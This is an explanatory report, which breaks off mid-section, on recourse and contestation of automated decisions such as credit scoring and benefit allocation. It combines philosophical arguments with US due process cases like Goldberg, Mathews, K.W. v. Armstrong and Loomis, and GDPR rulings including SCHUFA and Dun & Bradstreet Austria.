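# Contestability and recourse in AI systems that make binding decisions

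## What are recourse and contestation?

Recourse and contestation are two ways to respond to an unfavourable decision by an automated system, such as the refusal of a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. Recourse is a change a person can make to their circumstances to get a better decision in future. Contestation is a challenge to the decision already made, on the ground that it was wrong or unlawful. Computer scientists have worked mainly on recourse and lawyers mainly on contestation, and a method that works for one can be useless for the other.

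The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. The decision-maker is the agency or firm that uses the system, and it is responsible for the outcome even if no employee looked at the file. A decision is binding if it takes effect on the decision subject unless someone reverses it. One way to get a decision reversed is human review, in which a person with the power to change the decision reconsiders it.

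### From features to a decision

A lender cannot know on the day of an application whether the applicant will repay, so it relies on recorded facts about them. The facts that its model uses, such as income or length of employment, are called features. The model combines the features into a score, often an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender sets a threshold that the score must reach. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice of threshold as ethical, because predictions are never perfect and the lender must accept some risk of refusing people who would have repaid.

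Take an invented applicant, Ana, and a lender that approves anyone who scores 10 or more.

| Feature | Ana's file | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | +4 per $10,000 | +16 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −6 each | −12 |
| Years in current job | 1 | +2 per year | +2 |
| Debt | $20,000 | −3 per $10,000 | −6 |
| Score | | | 0 |

Ana scores 0 and the system refuses her. Many real models are far harder to understand than this one, but logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, also multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

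Freiesleben and colleagues define two senses in which the refusal could be wrong. In the first, Ana would have repaid the loan. In the second, her true features warrant approval, and the lender refused her only because its model misjudges the probability of repayment or its file is inaccurate. A refusal can be wrong in the first sense without being wrong in the second, because even a lender with a perfect file and a perfectly accurate probability would turn away some borrowers who would have repaid.

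### What a refused applicant may want

Ana may simply want an explanation of why the lender refused her. American lenders must send refused applicants an adverse action notice listing the principal reasons, and hers might list missed payments and high debt. Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual explanation, gives different feature values that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

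Ana may also want to know whether the lender should be using this model at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this justification. It concerns the system as a whole, so a well-justified system can still be wrong about Ana. It covers how reliable the system is, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether it rests on legitimate considerations. The developers and the lender have to show that the system meets these standards, and experts have to check.

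Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. Ana needs ten more points, which she could get by earning $25,000 more or by staying in her job for five more years. Paying off all her debt would add only six points, but a $10,000 rise in income would add the other four. She can't change her past missed payments. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) formalize this idea in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They write a person's features as a list of numbers *x* and a change to those features as another list *a*. The person has recourse if the set *A(x)* of changes open to them includes some *a* for which the model approves *x + a*. Ana's features are (4, 2, 1, 2), and a $25,000 rise in her income is the change (2.5, 0, 0, 0).

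Whether a person has recourse depends on which changes *A(x)* includes. An actionable feature is one the person can change, such as income but not age. Some features can change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose it. If no available change reaches the threshold, the person has no recourse and will be refused for as long as the lender keeps the model. A lender can cause this just by raising its threshold. Where recourse exists, Ustun and colleagues propose that the lender send a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each bring approval. Their hypothetical borrower could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

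Contestation starts from the possibility that the refusal was wrong. Suppose both missed payments in Ana's file belong to someone else with the same name. Without them she scores 12, so she qualified on the day she applied. Removing only one would raise her score to 6, which is not enough. Wachter and colleagues note that a challenge can aim to cancel a decision or to replace it, and Ana wants hers replaced. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn a decision. A creditor's letter with someone else's date of birth on it might be enough to trigger a review, but to overturn the refusal Ana has to show that neither missed payment was hers.

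Information that helps a person seek recourse tends not to help them contest a decision, and vice versa. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer would have hired with one more year of experience, and would also have hired if he were white. The first fact helps Kenji plan, while the second gives him grounds for a complaint but no useful advice. People cannot change most of the features that an employer may not lawfully consider, so a tool that searches only features people can change will miss most of them. The relationship between the parties also differs, because a person seeking recourse trusts the decision-maker's advice, whereas a person contesting a decision is looking for a mistake that the decision-maker may prefer not to disclose.

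Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, use "recourse" more broadly, for any systematic way of getting bad decisions reversed. They distinguish "appeal", for faulty or incomplete data, from recourse "narrowly conceived", the sense used in most technical work. They suggest that a refusal letter should offer both. It would list the changes that would bring approval, invite the applicant to appeal if the file should already show those values, and otherwise set a date for making the changes. This letter is sensible, but it would not help Ana, because the error is in her payment history, which a recourse tool leaves out because she cannot change it. If the letter listed an income of $65,000, she would compare that with her real income of $40,000 and find nothing to appeal.

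Even a full explanation might not help her much. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a borrower who understands why she was refused but cannot verify her data or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may receive no reason, receive a reason they cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to submit it, reach a reviewer who applies no clear standard, or win and see nothing corrected. Laws on explanation deal mostly with the first.

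Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had finished, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system got a favourable result in 101 of 109, and challengers without it in 1 of 11. This is weak evidence that access wins cases. Stewart says selection almost certainly explains the gap, and one coding rule may exaggerate it. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system. People with good cases would tend to meet that test regardless of what the other side had disclosed.

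### Where the two lines of research came from

The legal line of research is older than the technical one. In 2008 Citron's *Technological Due Process* described American agencies whose computers had gone from helping officials apply the rules to terminating people's Medicaid and food stamps themselves. Notices were inadequate, some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. The technical line owes much to European data protection law. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and obtain better ones later, without disclosing the model's internal workings. Ustun and colleagues pursued only the third aim, and a large field followed them. By 2022, *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, by Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, listed more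 than 50 technical papers. Computer scientists made no comparable effort on contestation. Among lawyers, Kaminski and Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, at a time when most American proposals dealt with the oversight of whole systems.

### The moral case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is valuable because it helps people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. If the loan is refused, every later step is disrupted. They cite a New Jersey study of people who had lost their driving licences, often for reasons unrelated to safe driving. Of these people, 42% reported losing their jobs as well, and 45% of those who lost their jobs could not find another. People who expect setbacks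 like these, with no way to recover, have little reason to make long-term plans.

For this reason the authors care less about reversing any single decision than about a lasting assurance that decisions can be reversed. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that some goods matter because they would deliver a benefit across many possible situations. A friend, for example, favours you now and would still favour you if your luck turned. On this view, having recourse means knowing that if a decision went against you, you could do something about it. Kantians can reach the same conclusion through dignity, which many of them tie to the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

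The argument supports recourse only where the recommended change is realistic, and Ana would have to raise her income by more than 60%. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano themselves warn that such advice implies that people who fail to follow it have only themselves to blame. That implication is even crueller if the real cause of the decision is a namesake's missed payments. Huang and Grote also mention the worry that decision-makers can use recommendations to steer how people live.

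### The moral case for explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends a broader interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within a system of rules. This includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account afterward for mistakes and unfairness. Recourse falls under the second of these and contestation under the third. Vredenburgh connects the two by arguing that planning ahead is rational only for people who are reasonably confident that they can get mistakes corrected.

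Vredenburgh argues that this interest justifies a right because it is weighty and under threat, explanations are necessary to protect it, and the burden of providing them is tolerable. The interest is weightiest in institutions, public or private, that hold power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid. Her claim that explanations are necessary is more contentious, since evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who was qualified for a string of low-skill service jobs but got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people have no one with that expertise to help them, so they are unlikely to see that an employer's use of a test result is objectionable unless they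 know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job.

She has to choose between simple explanations, which may be too crude to help anyone, and detailed personal ones, which would burden decision-makers too much. She proposes a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help people use it. This works well when the rule itself is at fault. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and anyone with seasonal work who knew that could see why it produced false debts. It works less well for Ana. Learning that missed payments count against applicants will not lead her to the namesake, so she needs to see the two entries in her own file.

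Other philosophers reject the right itself. *No right to an explanation* argues that people usually have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Huang and Grote report a related complaint that such a right requires algorithms to be more open than service industries and public policy are. Vredenburgh can accept the comparison because her argument applies equally to opaque bureaucracies and opaque software. She points out that, under British guidance, employers should already have clear disciplinary rules and record their reasons.

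People who agree that Ana should be able to challenge the refusal may disagree about why. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of contestation in correcting errors from its value in respecting a person's dignity. If only correcting errors mattered, a lender that caught every mixed-up file through its own audits would not owe Ana a chance to speak, but it would if dignity also mattered. American law draws on both ideas when the state makes the decision. In such cases, according to *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the Constitution often requires contestability as an element of due process.

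## What does due process require when a government decides by algorithm?

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This section concerns procedural due process, which governs how a government reaches its decision. The government must generally tell people about a decision against them and give them a chance to respond. Courts worked out the details in disputes about human officials and have since had to apply them to software.

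Due process binds governments, not private firms. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted as the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the US Supreme Court described procedural due process as a constraint on "governmental decisions". Ana, the invented loan applicant, therefore has no constitutional claim against a private lender and must rely on whatever duties statutes impose on the lender. If a state agency cut off her welfare benefits because of the same mixed-up file, it would owe her due process.

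### Notice and a hearing

The basic rule on notice comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to sue it for mismanagement. The bank announced the proceeding only in a local newspaper, as state law allowed. The Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to inform the people affected and let them object. A newspaper notice was enough for beneficiaries the bank could not trace, but the bank should have written to those whose addresses it had. Notice cannot be a "mere gesture" and must be given in a way that someone who really wanted to inform an absent person might choose.

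After *Mullane* addressed whether notice arrives, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) addressed what notice must contain and what must follow it. New York City sent welfare recipients a letter giving its reasons for stopping their aid. They had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement but not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and a full hearing was available only afterward. The city argued that the later hearing was enough and that earlier ones would waste public money. The Court disagreed, because a recipient cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting.

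The Court required a hearing before the cut-off, though it did not have to resemble a trial. The recipient had to receive timely notice with detailed reasons and have a chance to present evidence and arguments orally and cross-examine adverse witnesses. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to provide one. The official deciding the case had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review. The official had to base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and to state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

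*Goldberg* also repeated an older principle that when the government's case depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person has a chance to show that the evidence is untrue. Much of the litigation over algorithms concerns this principle, because people cannot cross-examine a score as they could a witness.

Justice Black dissented, arguing that the majority was simply weighing interests and that nothing indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later, in *Mathews*, the Court weighed the interests differently.

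### The three factors in *Mathews*

Eldridge was receiving disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He replied that it already had enough, and his benefits stopped. He could have had a full hearing afterward, but decisions in such cases were taking more than a year. He sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before his benefits were cut off, and lost.

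To decide what process is due, the Court said, judges should weigh three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a mistaken cut-off to do less harm than in *Goldberg*. Decisions about these benefits also relied mostly on doctors' reports, where a witness's honesty is rarely in question, and hearings on demand would have been expensive.

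The Court also relied on the agency's openness. Before cutting off Eldridge's benefits, the agency had told him its tentative reasons, and its policy was to summarize the evidence and give recipients full access to the information it had used. An agency with a secret model cannot offer the same openness, so *Mathews* supports it less than the result might suggest.

### How an error rate enters the balance

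About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities take part in an Idaho Medicaid program that pays for care at home or in the community. Each year an assessor interviews the participant, usually with a guardian or relative, and fills in a form about their needs. Software converts the answers into a budget by adding and subtracting amounts, much as Ana's lender added up points. For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs. Participants sued after Idaho reduced budgets in 2011. The main ruling on the software is *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho.

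If the software cuts a participant's budget by $5,000, the private interest is easy to establish because the money pays for services such as nursing and help with eating. Idaho did not dispute that this interest was substantial.

The software's error rate belongs to the second factor. One Idaho official estimated that about 15% of participants had a calculated budget that might need to be raised, and another estimated up to 10%. In a program of 3,600 people, that is roughly 360 to 540 whose budgets might have been too low. These were estimates because Idaho had never checked how many budgets were too low. It had reason to check, since so many of the 3,512 participant records it started with had errors or gaps that it built the tool from only 733.

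The financial value of an extra safeguard depends partly on the error rate. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *q* the share of those errors that the safeguard would correct, *L* the loss from each error and *c* the cost of the safeguard per decision. The safeguard is financially worthwhile if *p × q × L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a human review of every budget would correct half of the errors, and each error costs the participant $5,000. The review is then worth $250 per budget at an error rate of 10%, $375 at 15% and $25 at 1%. A more accurate model therefore weakens the case for extra safeguards, although the Supreme Court did not use a formula and said that financial cost alone does not settle the question.

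The result changes if only people who ask for a review get one. Idaho's former reconsideration process, in which a person checked the software's figure, increased 62% of the budgets it reviewed. If each increase corrected a $5,000 error, a review on request would be worth $3,100 on average. The 62% is not the software's overall error rate, since people whose budgets were too low had more reason to ask. The parties in *Mathews* similarly disputed the reversal rate, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on the cases counted. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

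*Mathews* also ties the required procedures to the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That standard could hurt someone whose case a generally accurate model gets badly wrong. Idaho used similar reasoning when it argued that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge Winmill answered that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was adequate.

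A safeguard's value, *q* in the calculation, depends on what the person can see. An Idaho participant's budget depended partly on scores for their abilities and behavior, which an assessor recorded in a test booklet and copied onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change the budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy the questions or use it at a hearing, because its publisher wanted the test kept confidential to protect sales. Without the booklet, they had no way to prove a scoring mistake. The judge weighed the publisher's possible losses against the risk of error and found a due process violation. He added that a protective order and limiting access to the relevant pages could prevent most of the harm to the publisher.

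The third factor, cost, did not help Idaho much either. Officials reviewing an appeal could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, but Idaho had never defined the phrase. The judge reasoned that writing a definition would cost something but then save money by shortening hearings.

On March 28, 2016, the judge granted the participants partial summary judgment, deciding some of their claims without a trial. He held that the software's unreliability itself violated due process. He gave Idaho 90 days to submit plans for letting participants use the booklet in appeals, making sure each had a suitable representative, defining "health and safety", and improving and regularly testing the software. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the software, he told the parties to try to agree on a solution. The court approved a settlement later that year.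 The ACLU of Idaho, which is involved in the suit, says on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that Idaho has still not introduced a fair system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

### Notices generated by software

Idaho's notices were a separate problem. The software automatically exported each budget into a notice and attached copies of the assessment and calculation, but a participant could see every dollar amount and still not know why the total had fallen. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed a preliminary injunction that barred Idaho from cutting budgets without proper notice (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

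Judge Winmill had already rejected two versions of the notice, and in 2016 he rejected a third. It had a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". An assessor who had relied on someone else's comments could tick the box without explaining anything, and the participant would not know what to dispute. He suggested separating the two words and requiring an explanation whenever the assessor had only verified a change.

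Michigan used software to compare the names of people receiving food assistance with a police database of outstanding felony warrants. According to Justia's summary of *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a match automatically closed the person's file and generated a notice that benefits were ending. The lead plaintiff, Walter Barry, had a warrant in his name because someone had stolen his identity.

Better matching would have helped Barry, but it would not have made the policy lawful. Michigan's system checked whether a person had a warrant, but federal law disqualifies people who are fleeing to avoid prosecution. Many people with a warrant are not fleeing and may not know about it.

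The trial court certified a class, granted the plaintiffs summary judgment and permanently barred Michigan from disqualifying people solely because of a warrant. The Sixth Circuit affirmed in *Barry v. Lyon* on August 25, 2016, so this case, unlike the others over benefits and jobs, ended in a final judgment upheld on appeal. The judges also found the notices inadequate, in part because they did not tell recipients how to lift the disqualification, Courthouse News Service reported. Due process cases seldom discuss this kind of information about recourse. The class had about 20,000 members, and the ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* estimates that the ruling cleared the way for $60 million in back benefits.

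### Scores that people cannot check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a teacher who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to keep at most 15% of teachers with ineffective ratings. Nine teachers and their union sued, which led to the 2017 decision *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

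SAS treated the model as a trade secret and would not disclose it even to the district, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that correcting a known mistake in one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. The judge concluded that teachers could not verify their own scores without the data behind everyone else's.

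The judge relied on an earlier case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), about two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The controllers knew the general testing methods and could question the laboratory's director, but an appeals court held that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. The Houston district likewise gave teachers general descriptions of the model but nothing that would let them check a particular score. The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said the proper remedy was then to overturn the district's policy of using the scores.

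The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores were volatile, biased against teachers of certain classes and too weakly related to good teaching to be a rational basis for dismissal. The judge replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On his reasoning, a school district may rate teachers with a crude model as long as the teachers can check that it calculated their scores correctly. That reasoning is in tension with *K.W.*, where the court treated the software's unreliability as a violation in itself. Both rulings came from federal trial courts, and neither court is bound by the other's decision.

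Due process also depends on what the government takes away. The Houston opinion describes a 2016 Tennessee case in which teachers challenged a similar SAS model after missing out on bonuses. They had no property interest in a bonus, so their due process claim failed at the start. Most of the Houston teachers had contracts that gave them a property interest in their jobs.

The Houston court never finally decided whether the district had violated the Constitution, although its ruling is often described as a victory for the teachers. On May 4, 2017, the judge denied the district summary judgment on the procedural due process claim, which left that claim for trial, and granted it on all the others. The parties settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers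 had no way to independently test or challenge them, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Eric Loomis, a criminal defendant in Wisconsin, had less success. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and he said he had driven it only afterward. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because the developer would not disclose how COMPAS worked. The trial court refused, and the appeals court sent the due process question straight to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which decided it in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

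All seven justices ruled against him. They reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, even if he could not see how COMPAS turned them into a score. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required that reports carry warnings about the tool's secrecy and the concerns about its accuracy for minorities. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

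The two courts disagreed more about how much the score had mattered than about secrecy. Houston had also argued that its score was only one factor, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore it, given the district's policy of removing teachers with low scores. Loomis had no comparable evidence about his judge. This distinction is fragile because people can seldom prove how much a score influenced a decision-maker, and an agency could avoid the Houston ruling by calling its scores advisory.

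### The European duty to hear people and give reasons

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration. It gives people the right to be heard before the authorities take any individual measure that would adversely affect them, and the right to see their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. The authorities must also give reasons for their decisions.

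Unlike American law, Article 41 has no property threshold, so the Tennessee teachers' claim would not have failed for that reason. It also explicitly states the duties to hear people and give reasons, whereas *Mathews* leaves judges to decide how much process each kind of case requires. However, its exception for business secrecy could lead to the same disputes as in Houston.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets out the right to good administration, applies directly only to the EU's own institutions, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014). But the court also treats this right as a general principle that national authorities must respect when they apply EU law. National law governs their other decisions. Data protection law adds separate rights against some automated decisions.

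In a case similar to Houston's, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts, and some ended up far from home despite asking for places nearby. In decision 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers. It held that people must be able to find out how such an algorithm works, including its criteria and the data it uses, and that judges must be able to review it fully. The court treated the algorithm as part of the administrative decision, so the ordinary duties of openness applied to it, whereas the Houston judge let the vendor keep its secrets as long as the district stopped using the scores.

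### Federal guidance on appeals

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American agencies for the president, also instructs them on "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies using such systems must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, without burdening them unnecessarily. If the law rules out an appeal, the agency must arrange another form of human oversight.

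The memorandum is weaker on notice than M-24-10, the 2024 guidance it replaced. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them, but the new memorandum's minimum practices do not. A right to appeal is of little use to someone who does not know that software was involved, although the constitutional rules on notice still apply whenever a protected interest is at stake. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Idaho's budgets, Michigan's warrant matching or Houston's teacher ratings.

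### Six requirements

The following six requirements are this report's own checklist, based on the cases above, and no court has adopted them as a set. They overlap with the *Goldberg* elements but treat access to evidence and a remedy as separate items, and they count help from a lawyer or other representative as part of the chance to answer. Under *Mathews*, a court would not require the full version of each in every case.

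1. Specific notice. *Mullane* requires notice that is likely to reach the person, and *Goldberg* requires detailed reasons. *K.W.* adds that someone whose benefits fall must learn what changed and what the assessor relied on.

2. Access to the evidence. *Goldberg* supports this in general, *K.W.* applies it to a scoring booklet and the Houston ruling to a model's output. *Loomis* points the other way where the score is one factor among several and the person can check the inputs.

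3. A timely chance to answer. *Goldberg* requires a hearing before the government cuts off subsistence benefits. *Mathews* allows a later hearing if less is at stake and the person has already had a chance to respond in writing. Under *K.W.*, people who cannot manage an appeal alone need a representative.

4. An impartial decider with power to reverse. *Goldberg* clearly requires impartiality. The power to reverse is more of an inference from the rule, repeated in *Mathews*, that a hearing must be meaningful. Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget themselves, and the court in *K.W.* did not order the state to give them that power.

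5. Reasons based on the record. *Goldberg* requires the official to decide on the evidence at the hearing and to say which evidence mattered. Article 41 of the EU Charter also imposes a duty to give reasons.

6. A remedy. The support here is the least direct. *Mathews* accepted a cut-off before any hearing partly on the understanding that people who won later would receive full back payments, and *Barry* opened the way to such payments for people whom Michigan had wrongly disqualified.

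## What can people in Europe and Britain demand after an automated decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers private firms as well as public authorities. Ana has no constitutional claim against an American lender, but she would have several claims under the GDPR against a European one. Article 22 restricts automated decisions and lets people challenge some of them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about how those decisions work. Under the GDPR, the decision subject is a "data subject", and any organization that determines why and how to process personal data is a "controller". Controllers include lenders and the credit agencies that score their applicants.

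### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects, or similarly significant effects, on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban, so a controller can break it even if nobody objects. The ban has three exceptions:

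- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller
- EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law determines the safeguards, so a welfare claimant's rights may differ from a loan applicant's.

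These rights fall short of a *Goldberg* hearing. The GDPR requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer can be an employee of the lender that refused the loan. Article 22 sets no standard for overturning a decision and does not suspend the decision while the person contests it. People also have to know about the right to human intervention to use it, and nearly two in five respondents to a survey for the Dutch data protection authority did not, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026).

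A controller could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that approach in a case about drivers dismissed by Uber, because the staff involvement was little more than symbolic. The Dutch regulator has since argued that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports. But if an employee has that power and studies each file, the decision falls outside Article 22 and the applicant loses the article's right to contest it.

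### When a score counts as a decision

Often one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

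The Court of Justice disagreed on December 7, 2023. It ruled that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender would then owe an explanation it usually could not give, while the credit agency, which could give one, would owe nothing.

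*SCHUFA* makes it harder to avoid the law by calling a score advisory, a tactic that *Loomis* leaves open to American agencies. It is still unclear what counts as "draws strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but one that weighs the score against a lot of other evidence may not. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, PPC Land reports.

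### The refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's leading judgment on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already disclosed her score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the firm disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again.

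The Vienna court suspected that the information was false because it showed CK to have very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The court's expert said that the firm should disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it disclosed. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand.

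The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data to reach a specific result. The Court's main reason was that the information is meant to help people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise, accessible and in plain language.

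A complex formula fails that test, and so does a detailed description of every step. Ana could work out her own score from four weights, but she could do little with the formula for a model that uses hundreds of features. However complex the model is, the controller must describe the process well enough for people to understand which of their data it used. But a short explanation is harder to verify than a formula, which is why the expert had asked for so much.

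The Court dealt separately with errors in the data. Article 15 also gives people access to their own personal data, including any credit profile created about them, so that they can check it. This right might help Ana more than an explanation would. Her file would show the two missed payments, and Article 16 would let her demand a correction.

### How different data would have changed the result

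One sentence of the judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The Court of Justice of the EU said that in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation as clear enough if it told her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the outcome. This resembles what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, although the Court did not use the word "counterfactual".

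The sentence gives the national court an option. It does not require controllers to provide counterfactuals, establish that a counterfactual is always enough, or specify which variation the controller must describe. Ana's lender could tell her that she would have been approved with an income of $65,000, or with a clean payment history. Both statements fit the Court's wording, but only the second would point her to the mistake.

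The wording is still usefully broader than most recourse methods because it refers to all the personal data that the controller took into account, including facts the person cannot change, such as payment history.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have.

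Unlike the Houston ruling, the European approach lets the decision-maker keep using a secret score, but gives the evidence to an authority or court to test. This works only if the authority or court has the necessary expertise, and it can be slow. In CK's case, which began with a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the Court of Justice's ruling.

### Is there a right to an individual explanation?

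Lawyers argued about what people could demand after an automated decision before the GDPR took effect. Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest the decision, but not an explanation. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals do not create binding duties by themselves.

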